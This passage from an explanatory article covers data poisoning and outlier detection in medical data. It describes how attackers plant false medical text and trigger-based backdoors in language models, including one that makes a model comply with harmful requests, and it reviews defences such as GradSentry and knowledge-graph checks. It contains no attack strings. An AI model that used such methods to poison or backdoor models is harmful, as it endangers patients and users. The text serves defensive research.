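In each group, 90 patients have neither variant, and some other difference clearly separates the ill ones from the healthy ones. If U causes the disease, an attacker has added the ten ill patients with W and the ten healthy patients with U. If W causes it, the attacker has added the other 20 patients who have a variant. The file is the same in both cases, and 20 of its 220 records, or 1/11, are false. A model that predicts illness from the wrong variant will miss 10% of the real ill patients, and a model that treats both variants alike will be wrong about 10% of either the ill or the healthy.

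More data would not help, because the attacker could add false records in the same proportion. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* confirms that the limit holds for any sample size. Random mistakes do much less damage. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that if fewer than half of the labels are flipped at random, many methods can become as accurate as desired with enough data.

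The limit concerns the worst possible data, so a model may do better on a particular file. It doesn't explain all of Sever's remaining error. With 1% malicious records, the limit rules out a guaranteed error below about 1%, but Sever's error on the spam data rose by more than four percentage points. Sever's guaranteed error bound grows with √ε, which is ten times ε when ε is 1%. Diakonikolas and colleagues think this rate is probably the best possible without stronger assumptions about the clean data.

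### When clean data have groups of their own

Both filters assume that clean records, or their gradients, do not vary too much in any one direction. In the worked example, a variance of 100 was suspicious because the analyst knew it should have been 1. Real variables are correlated, so clean data often vary much more in a few directions than in the rest. Diakonikolas and colleagues list this as a weakness of Sever and suggest developing a version that handles such data.

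In genetic data, ancestry can produce such a direction, as the map of Europe shows, and so can a disease that changes the activity of thousands of genes. If 1% of the patients had such a disease and their readings all moved the same way, those readings could raise the variance just as the false records did. The calculation cannot distinguish these patients' records from a planted group. An analyst would have to check what the flagged records have in common, such as a diagnosis, a hospital or the date on which a laboratory processed the samples.

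An analyst could rescale the data so that the variance is 1 in every direction, but this requires knowing how the clean data vary. Estimating that from the corrupted file takes about d²/ε² records, the same as for the genetic map. With 10,000 variables and 1% false records, that is about a trillion.

### Deep neural networks

Sever's theory also covers neural networks, but with a weaker guarantee. It ensures only that small changes to the model's coefficients cannot much improve its performance on clean data, and such a model can still be poor. The 2019 experiments tested only ridge regression and support vector machines.

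The number of parameters is another obstacle. A language model with 7 billion parameters has a gradient of 7 billion numbers for every training record. Storing the gradients for 10,000 records at two bytes per number would take 140 terabytes. The number of records required by the theory also grows with the number of parameters. For this model at 1% contamination, it would be on the order of 700 billion, again leaving out constants and logarithms.

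Researchers therefore often search a smaller set of variables. According to the chapter on poisoning in the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), defences for deep networks often look for suspicious directions in the network's learned representation, the list of perhaps a few thousand numbers into which an inner layer converts each input. But a network trained on poisoned data may have learned a representation in which the false records look normal. Diakonikolas and colleagues had already asked how to learn a representation safely from corrupted data.

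Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, use gradients to protect a language model from backdoors, which are learned responses that appear only when an input contains a planted trigger. They calculate each record's gradient for the model's last layer only, and keep an eighth of its rows and an eighth of its columns, which leaves about 2 million numbers per record for the model they tested, Llama-2-7B. They then measure how evenly the gradient is spread over different directions. They argue that a clean record mostly reinforces what the model already does, so its gradient is concentrated in a few directions, while a poisoned record must also teach the model to respond to the trigger, which spreads its gradient over more.

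GradSentry scores each record separately and uses the others only to set the threshold, so it can work even when most of the file is poisoned. Sever, by contrast, looks for a direction shared by many records.

The researchers tested GradSentry on four question-and-answer datasets with four kinds of trigger. They poisoned one record in ten to teach the model to add a malicious link to its answers. Without a defence, the trigger worked in 50–99.5% of cases. In the results they report, GradSentry found every poisoned record, and the trigger never worked on models trained on the remaining data. Those models' accuracy on ordinary questions stayed within two percentage points of the undefended models' accuracy.

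GradSentry was less precise about which records to keep. On one of the four data sets, its scores imply that only 54–58% of the records it flagged were poisoned and that it discarded 8–10% of the clean ones. The check took 20–50 milliseconds per record, or about 6 to 14 hours for a million records. That is practical for fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts an existing model with a fairly small data set, but the original training data of a large language model contain far more records.

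These results are encouraging for one kind of poisoned data. Every attack added the same unusual ending to the answers, and all four methods of planting the trigger came from earlier papers, so nobody had designed them to evade this score. A false medical statement in ordinary language needs neither a trigger nor an unusual ending, and its gradient may look much like that of a true statement the model has not seen before.

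## False text and images planted in medical training data

Developers train large language models mostly on text from the public web, where anyone can publish false medical advice. A false statement about a vaccine usually has the same vocabulary and grammar as a true one, so it is an inlier, and range checks don't apply to it. Its effect is also harder to measure than a wrong dose, because the model answers in free text.

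In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of planting false medical articles in The Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources that developers often use to train language models. According to TechSpot's report on the study, they chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. These topics appeared in about 4.5% of The Pile's documents.

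The paper's supplement lists seven of the 22 sources as vulnerable to false text, including general web pages, discussion sites and video subtitles. It lists the other 15 as stable, usually because someone reviews new material or the collection is closed. Wikipedia is listed as stable because its editors remove most vandalism, although anyone can change an article. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that about 27.4% of the medical concepts in The Pile came from unmoderated web sources.

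### One false token in 100,000

The first experiments used language models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 31.4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from clean text, and six others learned from text in which false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the total. The models then completed short openings, such as the name of a disease followed by "treatment", and reviewers read hundreds of the resulting passages to judge whether they could harm a patient. TechSpot reports that the poisoned models produced more harmful content about both the targeted topics and other medical subjects.

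The researchers then reduced the amount of false text to find the smallest share with a measurable effect. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the result: replacing 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with false statements about vaccines increased harmful content by 4.8%. This test used 2,000 false articles and a larger model, with 4 billion parameters.

The 4.8% is almost certainly a rise in percentage points, or about 48 additional harmful passages per 1,000. A relative rise of 4.8% would be too small to detect with only hundreds of passages. Even if half of the clean model's passages were harmful, it would add only 2.4 points, while chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 3 points with 500 passages from each model. TechSpot also reports that over 7% of the answers contained incorrect information at this poisoning rate. That figure is a total, so it need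 not conflict with the 4.8% increase.

The poisoned models scored as well as the clean ones on five medical tests, including MedQA, which has 1,273 questions from medical licensing exams. Errors confined to one topic may barely change the overall score. Suppose 13 of the MedQA questions concern a poisoned topic, and a model that normally answers 30% of questions correctly gets all 13 wrong. It would lose about four correct answers, lowering its score by 0.3 percentage points. That drop would be too small to notice, because the standard error of a 30% score on this test is 1.3 points. Models this small may also score little better than chance on exam questions, in which case their scores could not fall much.

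Alber and colleagues tried three common remedies on their 4-billion-parameter models:

- They added an instruction to follow evidence-based medicine and avoid harmful answers.
- They supplied the model with a related abstract from PubMed, the database of medical papers, before it answered.
- They trained a more heavily poisoned model further on 16,407 medical questions and answers.

None of these remedies significantly reduced the harmful content. But the first two had only a 4.8-point rise to undo, and the test could easily have missed a remedy that removed half of it. The models had also never learned to follow instructions, according to the supplement, so the first two might work better on a commercial chatbot.

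### Checking answers against known facts

Alber and colleagues' own defence checks a model's answers instead of its training data. It uses a knowledge graph, a database of facts in three parts, such as "aspirin, may treat, headache". Their graph, called BIOS, holds 416,302 such facts about 21,706 medical concepts, which a program extracted from PubMed. The check works as follows:

1. Another language model, GPT-4, picks out the medical claims in an answer and puts them into the three-part form.
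2. A search program finds the closest concepts and relationship in the graph, so "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma".
3. The check accepts the claim if the graph contains it and flags it otherwise.
4. It reverses this verdict for denials. The graph does not list aspirin as a treatment for bleeding strokes, so the check accepts the claim that aspirin does not treat them.

The check found 91.9% of the harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. It classified 78.1% of all passages correctly. These figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the check also flagged about 56% of the harmless ones.

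A hospital's chatbot should give far fewer harmful answers than appeared in the test. If 50 answers in 1,000 were harmful, the check would catch 46 of them but also flag about 536 harmless ones. Only 8% of its alarms would be correct, and it would flag more than half of all answers. This estimate assumes that ordinary harmless answers resemble those in the test, which may be too pessimistic.

The lookup itself was 99.4% accurate on facts taken from the graph and shuffled versions of them. Some of the false alarms must therefore come from the first step, in which GPT-4 turns free text into claims. Others come from gaps in the graph, because the check treats any missing claim as false.

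These gaps have a large effect when the check uses a second graph, UMLS, which links the terms of over 200 medical vocabularies but records few other relationships. For example, it does not connect appendicitis with appendectomy, the operation that treats it. The reported results imply that the check flagged about 92% of the harmless passages with this graph.

Even with a fuller graph, the check would reject correct claims about a new drug until someone added the drug. It would also accept advice that has since proved harmful if the graph still contained it. The three-part form does not include the dose or the patient's age, so a recommendation of the right drug at ten times the right dose could pass.

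### 250 documents and a trigger

Unlike the false vaccine articles, which could affect any answer about vaccines, a backdoor affects only inputs that contain its trigger, so ordinary tests can miss it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how many documents it takes to plant a backdoor. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 to 260 billion tokens, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the training text. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

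A successfully poisoned model produced random tokens after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise. These models did not learn to give false medical advice.

The researchers considered an attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, by more than 50. A perplexity of 50 means that each token is about as hard to guess as one of 50 equally likely options. The attack did not succeed with 100 documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 for every model size.

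The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the standard 600-million-parameter model. The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smaller model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest one's. An earlier study by Zhang and colleagues had assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the text, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

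Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with two other backdoors. In one, an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after the trigger. The researchers varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. In the other, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned during fine-tuning to comply with harmful requests only when they contained the trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

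The number of poisoned examples needed varied somewhat, and was higher when the researchers packed many of them into the same training step. They suspect that the number of steps containing any poisoned examples is what matters, but they did not confirm this.

Getting 250 documents into a large web collection would probably not be hard. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training collection. That is 270 times the share of false text in the vaccine experiment, so Wikipedia may be less stable than the supplement says.

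It is less clear whether such a backdoor would still work in a finished product. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted during initial training survive the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot, but further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. They also note that more complicated behaviour might require more poisoned examples.

### When the count matters and when the fraction does

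The 250-document result seems to contradict the earlier cases, in which the damage depended on the contamination fraction. Alber and colleagues also assumed that the fraction matters. TechSpot quotes their estimate that a similar attack on Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would need 40,000 articles. That is 20 times the 2,000 in their own experiment, because the training text is 20 times as long. If only the number of articles mattered, 2,000 would be enough for Llama 2 as well.

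The difference is probably due to how much clean data counteracts each attack. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so the poisoned documents are almost the only evidence the model has of what should follow it, however much other text there is. But true statements about vaccines become more numerous as the training text grows, and the false ones have to outweigh them.

Suppose every real patient needs 30 mg of a drug a week, and an attacker adds 250 records with a dose of 100 mg. If a model recommends the average dose, its recommendation returns to nearly 30 mg as more real records are added. But suppose the false records also carry a clinic code that no real record has, and an analyst fits a regression with a separate term for that code. The model will then recommend 100 mg for patients with that code, however many real records without it are added.

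| Correct records | False records | Contamination fraction | Average dose (mg) | Regression, patients without the code (mg) | Regression, patients with the code (mg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 | 20% | 44.0 | 30 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 250 | 2.4% | 31.7 | 30 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 250 | 0.025% | 30.02 | 30 | 100 |

The regression learns the backdoor equally well from every file, because only the false records determine the term for the code. The dose for everyone else doesn't change, so a test on real patients would find nothing wrong.

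The number of false records is enough to determine their effect here only because the clinic code gives them their own term in the model. Without that term, they share the slope and intercept with the correct records, and their effect depends on what fraction of the data they make up, as in the attacks on the warfarin model. A single extreme record can still shift an average or a least-squares line by a large amount, but a larger file requires a more extreme value. A range check limits how extreme a value can be, so the effect on both the average and the line then depends on the fraction of false records. The check does nothing against false records that use the clinic code.

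Huber's loss would not help against the code either, because the regression fits the false records exactly and their residuals are zero. Their leverage is more informative, since each false record has a leverage of 1/250, about 2,000 times the average in the largest file. But 250 real patients with a rare disease recorded in its own column would have the same leverage.

The design of the fine-tuning experiment fits this explanation. For every poisoned request with the trigger, Souly and colleagues included one harmful request without it, followed by a refusal. Only the number of harmless examples varied independently. The model was therefore always trained on equal numbers of examples for and against complying with harmful requests, and the trigger distinguished them. The experiment shows that unrelated data does not weaken a backdoor, but it doesn't test the effect of adding more contradicting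 data.

### Planted and mislabelled scans

Models that read X-rays and other scans can have backdoors too. The trigger might be a small mark in the image that makes the model classify a lung as healthy, whatever else the scan shows.

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 security studies in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*. They conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health care model regardless of the size of its training data, typically with a success rate of at least 60%, meaning that at least 60% of inputs with the trigger produce the planted behaviour. For convolutional neural networks, which are commonly used to read scans, they give a success rate of 70–95% with data sets of 10,000 to 1 million images.

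The evidence for scans is weaker than these figures suggest. Abtahi and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They say the tests behind the figures used versions of CIFAR and ImageNet, two collections of everyday photographs, and "some medical imaging datasets". They state that 200–400 poisoned images are enough whether a network learns from 10,000 images or a million, and cite *BadNets* (2019), which is best known for experiments on handwritten digits and street signs. Their main reference for vision transformers, a newer type of image model, dates from 2018, two years before researchers introduced these models.

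Most of the fine-tuning studies behind the claim that the size of the data set hardly matters did not test it directly. Souly and colleagues write that none of the earlier fine-tuning studies they discuss examined how an attack's success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data. Those studies include the two that Abtahi and colleagues cite for fine-tuned language models. The best evidence for the claim is therefore the 250-document study, which used text data and tested backdoors with triggers. Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge that its largest model had 13 billion parameters, while health care increasingly uses models with more than 100 billion.

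One proposed explanation for why an attack needs a constant number of poisoned images, even in a larger data set, is that training repeats the data. Training often goes through a data set three to five times, so a model processes 250 poisoned images 750 to 1,250 times. But it processes each clean image just as often, so the poisoned fraction stays the same. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning went through the data only once, and the number of poisoned examples still mattered far more than their fraction.

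The review opens with a hypothetical model that misses early lung cancer in certain demographic groups because 250 of its million training images were poisoned. If these images had no artificial trigger, correctly labelled scans from the same groups would counteract their effect. For example, if the training data contained 2,000 correctly labelled early cancers from one such group and an attacker added 250 similar scans labelled healthy, with nothing else to distinguish the two sets, a well-fitted model would estimate an 11% chance that such a scan is healthy and would still report cancer. With 20,000 correct scans, the estimate would be 1.2%. With 100, it would be 71%, and the model would miss the cancers. The success of such an attack therefore depends on the poisoned fraction of the group's scans, which makes patients from small groups the most exposed.

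Accidental labelling errors also show that the outcome does not depend only on the number of corrupted examples. If 2% of the labels in a dataset of a million scans are wrong at random, there are 20,000 wrong labels, 80 times as many as in the hypothetical attack, but a model can still learn from the correct majority. This does not contradict Abtahi and colleagues, whose claim is only about deliberate poisoning.

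An accident can have the same effect as a deliberately planted trigger. Suppose one scanner prints a small mark in the corner of each image, and a clerk mistakenly uploads 250 of its cancer scans with the label "healthy". If the training data contains few other scans from that machine, the model may learn that the mark means a healthy patient. Comparing the share of scans labeled "healthy" across scanners would reveal the mistake, just as comparing contributors could reveal false warfarin doses.

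A hospital can also acquire a backdoor as part of a ready-made model. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that clinical researchers often build on publicly shared language models, some of them trained on patient records with the names removed. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that one poisoned commercial model could affect 50 to 200 institutions, though this is a projection, not a count of real cases.

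As a defence, Abtahi and colleagues propose running several models on the same scan, including models from other companies and earlier versions of the same model, and asking radiologists to review systematic disagreements. This could work if only one model had the backdoor, but models trained on the same poisoned scans might all make the same mistake. The backdoor would also cause a disagreement only once a patient's scan contained the trigger. They describe the proposal as unvalidated and have not assessed its cost. Filters that look for a direction shared by many records could examine the training scans beforehand, if the network's internal representation separates marked scans from the rest.

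### A false recommendation in a discharge note

A model trained on clean data can still repeat a false statement included in its prompt. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* by Omar and colleagues, who tested 20 language models with 3.4 million prompts. The material included real hospital discharge notes with a false recommendation inserted, health myths from social media and 300 scenarios that clinicians had approved. Models repeated false recommendations from the notes, and their safety filters could not reliably tell true claims from invented ones in familiar clinical language.

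This error occurs when the model is used, like the 160 kg weight entered into a finished dosing model. It can still affect other patients if the hospital stores the model's summary in the patient's record and later trains another model on those records. Abtahi and colleagues warn of a similar cycle with programs that write clinical notes and are then trained on them.

Cleaning the training data cannot prevent such an error. A knowledge-graph check might flag a recommendation that is wrong for everyone, but it would miss a penicillin recommendation for a patient whose allergy appears only in an older note. Catching that would require comparing the current note with the rest of the patient's record, much as a delta check compares a blood result with the previous one.

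A program that summarises medical notes should not silently correct whatever looks wrong. A doctor may have deliberately prescribed an unusually high dose because the patient no longer responds to the normal one. If the program changed it to the usual dose, the summary would look more plausible, but the patient could receive too little of the drug. The program could instead keep the prescribed dose in the summary, add a warning and ask the doctor to confirm it, but staff would have to deal with false alarms.

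## Choosing a detector without deleting real patients

Most detectors described so far were built for one kind of data, such as children's weights or blood counts. A hospital can also use general-purpose outlier detectors, which work on almost any table of numbers. *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 of them on 57 data sets, a dozen of which it classes as healthcare.

Fourteen of the 30 methods are unsupervised and look for unusual records without labelled examples. Nine are supervised and learn from records labelled as normal or anomalous. The other seven are semi-supervised and mostly learn from a few labelled anomalies and many unlabelled records.

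### How a detector scores a record

Isolation forest, an unsupervised method, counts how many random cuts it takes to separate a record from all the others. It picks a variable at random, then splits the records at a random value between that variable's lowest and highest. It repeats this within each part until every record is alone or it reaches a set number of cuts. It builds many such trees and averages each record's counts across them.

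An unusual record tends to end up alone after very few cuts. In the potassium list from the first section, one reading was mistyped as 42 and the other nine lie between 3.8 and 4.4. The first cut has a 98% chance of falling between 4.4 and 42, which would isolate the false reading. If the clerk had typed 2.4 instead, the chance of isolating it with the first cut would be 70%.

The score is 2^(−h/c), where h is the record's average number of cuts and c is the average expected for a file of that size. A record that takes the expected number of cuts scores 0.5, and an obvious outlier scores close to 1. For ten readings, c is about 3.8 and the false 42 scores about 0.83.

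The local outlier factor (LOF) is also unsupervised. It compares the distance between a record and its nearest neighbours with the distances between those neighbours and their own. Suppose a file contains newborn babies, whose weights typically lie 0.05 kg apart, and adults, whose weights lie 1 kg apart. If a newborn and an adult are each recorded as 4 kg heavier than any other in their group, a detector based only on distance would treat them alike. LOF gives the newborn a score of about 4/0.05, or 80, and the adult a score of about 4. A record in a typical position scores about 1.

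A supervised random forest, the type of model that Sürmeli and colleagues used on blood samples, learns from labels instead. Training builds each tree from questions, such as whether potassium is above 6, that separate the labelled anomalies from the normal records. A new record's score is the share of trees that classify it as anomalous. The forest can learn to recognise errors that don't look extreme, but it may miss kinds of error that were absent from its labelled examples.

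### What the comparison found

Han and colleagues found that none of the 14 unsupervised methods was statistically better than the others across the 57 data sets. Some of the newer neural networks did worse than much simpler methods, partly because they have more settings to choose and no labels to guide the choice.

The researchers planted one type of anomaly at a time and found that a method's success depended on whether its assumptions matched the anomalies. LOF was best at finding local anomalies, which are unusual only compared with their neighbours. Distance to the nearest neighbours worked best for global anomalies, which lie far from everything else, as a value with a misplaced decimal point usually does. LOF did poorly on anomalies that form a cluster, as readings from a faulty batch of sensors might, because they are close enough to one another for their surroundings to look normally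 crowded.

Repeated errors caused a similar problem. When the researchers duplicated the anomalies up to six times, the median AUC of the unsupervised methods fell by 16%, while methods that used labels hardly changed. This is a form of masking. If a detector measures the distance to a record's fifth-nearest neighbour, a false record with five exact copies has a distance of zero.

With labels for just 1% of the anomalies in the training data, most semi-supervised methods beat the best unsupervised one. In a training file of 7,000 records, of which a typical 5% are anomalies, that is three or four labelled records. The median AUC at this level was 0.76 for the semi-supervised methods and 0.61 for the supervised ones. Most supervised methods needed labels for 10% of the anomalies to beat the best unsupervised method.

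Labels were less useful when the type of anomaly was known. The best unsupervised method beat most methods that used labels on local anomalies, global anomalies, and records whose values are individually ordinary but do not belong together. A hospital looking for swapped heights and weights may therefore do better with a check designed for swaps than with a general detector and a few labelled examples.

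### What newer benchmarks changed

*MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026) argues that ADBench is too small and that most of its outliers resemble random noise, differing from normal records on many variables at once. Such outliers favour simple distance methods. Some of ADBench's data sets are also nearly duplicates, including two files of fetal heart recordings.

In a test of 14 methods on 2,446 data sets, some methods did stand out this time. The best was OutFormer, a foundation model, meaning a neural network already trained on many other tables. It can score a new file without further training. Another foundation model in the test, TabPFN-OD, predicts each variable from the others and averages the errors, so it would give a high score to a child whose weight does not fit the recorded age and height.

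OutFormer had an average rank of 4.8 out of 14, compared with 9.6 for isolation forest, and was significantly better than every other method in paired tests. But its average rank also means that several other methods often beat it on individual data sets, so a hospital would still need to test the candidates on its own records.

The test was also easier than cleaning a hospital's file. The detectors were trained only on normal records, whereas a file that needs cleaning contains errors. For the part of the benchmark based on real faults and frauds, Ding and colleagues kept a data set only if a supervised random forest could separate its anomalies from the normal records with an AUC of at least 0.60. This excludes data sets whose anomalies look almost exactly like normal records, as many harmful errors do.

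Foundation models have also reduced the need for specialised methods that learn from a few labels. In *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection*, Yao, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran more than 700,000 experiments with 36 methods. They scored each method by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly its average positive predictive value as the threshold is lowered to find more anomalies. With five labelled anomalies per table, the foundation model LimiX scored 0.64 and a leading specialised method scored 0.58. The median for unsupervised methods was 0.37. The specialised methods remained competitive only when each table had a single labelled anomaly.

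Several of these researchers also worked on ADBench, so the two studies are not fully independent, but both found labels valuable. In the newer study, specialised detectors often missed types of anomaly that were absent from their examples, so a detector that has seen only misplaced decimal points may miss a weight entered in pounds. Labelling a normal record as an anomaly also usually did more damage than labelling an anomaly as normal, so a reviewer who is unsure whether a strange record belongs to a very sick patient should not label it an error.

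Some benchmarks contain anomalies that no detector can distinguish from normal records. *When Identical Rows Disagree* (Deng, 2026) examined 690 of the MacrOData files and found 137 in which an anomaly in the test data was identical to a normal record in the training data. Any detector that sees only those values must give both the same score. This usually lowered the best achievable AUC only slightly, and the AUC limit fell below 0.90 in only seven files.

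Repeated records had a larger effect. When Deng counted each distinct record only once, the AUC of each of four detectors changed by at least 0.05 on 50 to 61 of the files, and a different detector ranked best on 30. A row that occurs 500 times may represent 500 similar patients or one patient whom a faulty database query copied 500 times. The row itself doesn't show which, so an analyst has to find out where the copies came from before deleting them.

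### When the anomaly is a patient

Many of the "anomalies" in these benchmarks are correct records of people with a disease. In ADBench's Pima data set, the anomalies are the 268 women with diabetes, out of 768. In another, they are the 239 malignant samples out of 683 breast tissue samples.

A detector that did perfectly on the Pima benchmark would give every woman with diabetes a higher score than any woman without it. A researcher who used it to clean the file by deleting the highest-scoring third of the records would remove 256 of the 268 women with diabetes. The original Pima file also contains real errors, such as blood pressures of zero, but a detector gets no credit on the benchmark for finding them.

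A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a detector can find recording errors. A better test is to plant errors of the expected kinds in the hospital's own data and ask clinicians to judge a sample of what the detector flags, as Daymont and colleagues did with growthcleanr. The clinicians' review is needed because planted errors alone can't be used to estimate how many real patients the detector would remove.

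Even a good detector has difficulty separating errors from illness. Ruff and colleagues point out that healthy people often differ from one another at least as much as they differ from patients. A threshold low enough to catch subtle errors will then flag many healthy people as well as sick ones.

An analyst can limit the share of correct records that a detector flags, but not who they belong to. Deng uses a method called split conformal testing. The detector first scores a set of normal records that it did not learn from. For a new record, the method then calculates

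p = (1 + number of those records with a score at least as high) / (1 + number of those records).

If four of 999 normal records score at least as high as the new one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. Flagging only records with p ≤ 0.01 flags at most 1% of correct records on average, provided they come from the same population as the 999. But if a hospital has 10,000 correct records, 100 of which belong to patients with a rare disorder, the limit allows about 100 false alarms, and these could include all 100 of those patients' records.

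The hospital can check for this by calculating the share of records flagged in each diagnostic group, because a low overall rate can hide a high rate in one group. If the detector flags 200 of the 10,000 records, the overall rate is 2%. But if 30 of those 200 belong to the patients with the disorder, the rate is 30% for them and 1.7% for everyone else. This check works only for patients whose diagnosis is already in the file.

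### Why a model may need its rarest examples

Neural networks often memorise unusual training records. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Feldman argued that a model may need to do this to be as accurate as possible. A model has memorised a record's label if it predicts the label correctly after training on the record but probably would not have done so without it.

He starts from the observation that many data sets have a long tail, meaning many rare types that together make up a sizeable share of all cases. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 training records, and 1,000 rare conditions each affect one patient in 10,000. Together, these conditions affect 10% of patients. By chance, about 37% of the conditions will not appear in the training data, another 37% will appear exactly once, and 26% more than once.

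Assume that the model is right about patients with a given condition if it has seen at least one example of that condition, and wrong otherwise. Conditions missing from the file then cause errors for 3.7% of all future patients, and no training method can prevent those errors. If an analyst deletes every record that resembles no other, less than 4% of the file, the model also loses the conditions that appeared once, and the error rate doubles to 7.4%.

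Deleting a real patient's record does the most harm when the patient's condition appears only once in the data, because no other record can replace it. Deleting one of 1,000 similar patients would make almost no difference to the model.

Learning from isolated records also has a drawback, since some of them are wrong. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), notes that memorising many errors can make a model worse, and that it is unclear how well the theory applies to typical data sets. In the hospital example, learning from an isolated record helps only if such records are right more often than the prediction the model would otherwise make.

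How strongly a model memorises a record does not show whether the record is useful or false. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, explains that training on either a mislabelled record or a valuable rare one strongly affects the model's prediction for that record. Only the valuable record also helps the model predict at least one other case. Measuring this benefit requires a similar patient in the test data. For the rarest conditions there may be none, and a valuable record then looks as useless as an error.

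Memorised examples may also help with cases the model has never seen. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model can combine what it learned from separate rare examples. In medicine, this might help a patient who has two rare conditions that appear only separately in the training data.

### Accuracy before and after cleaning

Few studies seem to have measured a medical model's accuracy for each patient group before and after removing outliers. Most of the experimental evidence comes from other data, and it is mixed.

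*CleanML* (2019), a study of how data cleaning affects classification models, found that cleaning outliers mostly had no significant effect on performance. It attributes this to outlier detectors often flagging correct records and missing false ones. Results varied widely between data sets, and cleaning was much less likely to harm performance when the model and cleaning method were chosen by their measured performance.

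Cleaning can also hurt models that already cope well with errors. Yao and colleagues mislabelled some normal records as anomalies, then used a program called Cleanlab to filter out labels that looked wrong. On the same 0-to-1 scale, this raised the score of one sensitive model by 0.096 but lowered that of TabPFN, a more robust foundation model, by 0.032. They think the program removed difficult but correct records that the robust model needed. Their explanation fits Feldman's argument, but they report only average scores, so we can't tell which cases the model got wrong after cleaning.

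Removing outliers can help the group with the lowest accuracy. *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (2022) used MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which a model must judge whether one sentence follows from the other. An ordinary model classified 84.9% of all pairs correctly, but only 72.0% of those in its worst group. The paper's training method uses the examples that an earlier model got wrong, and removing outliers from those examples improved the worst group's accuracy.

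The improvement is consistent with the concern about rare patients, because the effect of cleaning on a group depends on whose records it removes. Few or none of the removed outliers came from the group that improved, and some were labelling errors. In the hospital example, the outliers are the rare patients themselves.

*Picket* (2020) describes a filter for corrupted tables that treated groups fairly evenly. On two demographic data sets, a 0-to-1 measure of equal treatment differed by less than 0.05 between majority and minority groups for most of the characteristics tested. Those characteristics were recorded for everyone, and a filter could still treat patients with a rare undiagnosed disease very differently. In *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models* (2019), cleaning census and credit data and removing poisoned records improved accuracy, but making the results fairer to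 the two groups compared took a separate step.

Small groups can also disappear from a dataset without an outlier detector. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) found that researchers, even in work on fairness, often drop small groups or merge them into an "other" category, usually for convenience and sometimes for privacy.

A hospital cannot count on other hospitals' data to replace the patients it deletes. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, combined intensive-care records from different sources and found that adding data could help or harm a model's performance for particular groups. Many intuitive ways of choosing the extra data were unreliable. Adding data and then adjusting the model's predictions gave better results for the groups.

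The strongest medical example is still the growth-chart study by Shyr and colleagues, who had to restore three patients with Marfan or Prader-Willi syndrome after data cleaning removed them.

### Alternatives to deleting a record

The best response to a suspicious record depends on whether anyone can still check it and what the model will do with it.

| Response | When it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|
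| Ask the source | Someone can repeat the measurement or check the original | A new blood sample when the old one may be mislabelled |
| Repair the value | The error has a recognisable form, and only one correction fits | A height and weight in each other's fields |
| Give the record less weight | Many records are slightly doubtful, and nobody can check them all | Imprecise matches between two laser scans |
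| Keep and flag it | The value is possible and may belong to a rare patient | A very tall child with no diagnosis |
| Withhold the prediction | A new case is unlike anything in the training data | A dose request for a patient with very unusual results |

Asking the source is the only response that provides new evidence, but it takes staff time. It makes most sense for records that affect a patient's current treatment or have high leverage in a model. It is often impossible for old records.

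Correcting a value can introduce a new error. A potassium level of 42 is probably 4.2 without its decimal point, but the clerk might also have swapped the digits of 2.4 and lost the point. Changing it to 4.2 would then hide a dangerously low level. If both corrections are plausible, the analyst should treat the value as missing. Keeping the original beside the corrected or missing value lets someone reverse the change later.

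Giving a record less weight is less drastic than deleting it but can cause the same harm. Under Huber's loss, a record whose residual r is larger in size than the limit δ effectively has a weight of δ/|r|. With a limit of 1.5 standard deviations, a patient six standard deviations from the prediction gets a weight of 0.25, so forty such patients count as much as ten ordinary ones. This is acceptable if the records are errors, but not if they belong to real patients for whom the model is least accurate.

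Keeping a flagged record lets the analyst fit the model with and without it. If the predictions hardly change for any group, it matters little whether the record stays. If they change a lot, the analyst knows to investigate that record first. The flag should also stay with the data so later users don't mistake an unverified value for a confirmed one.

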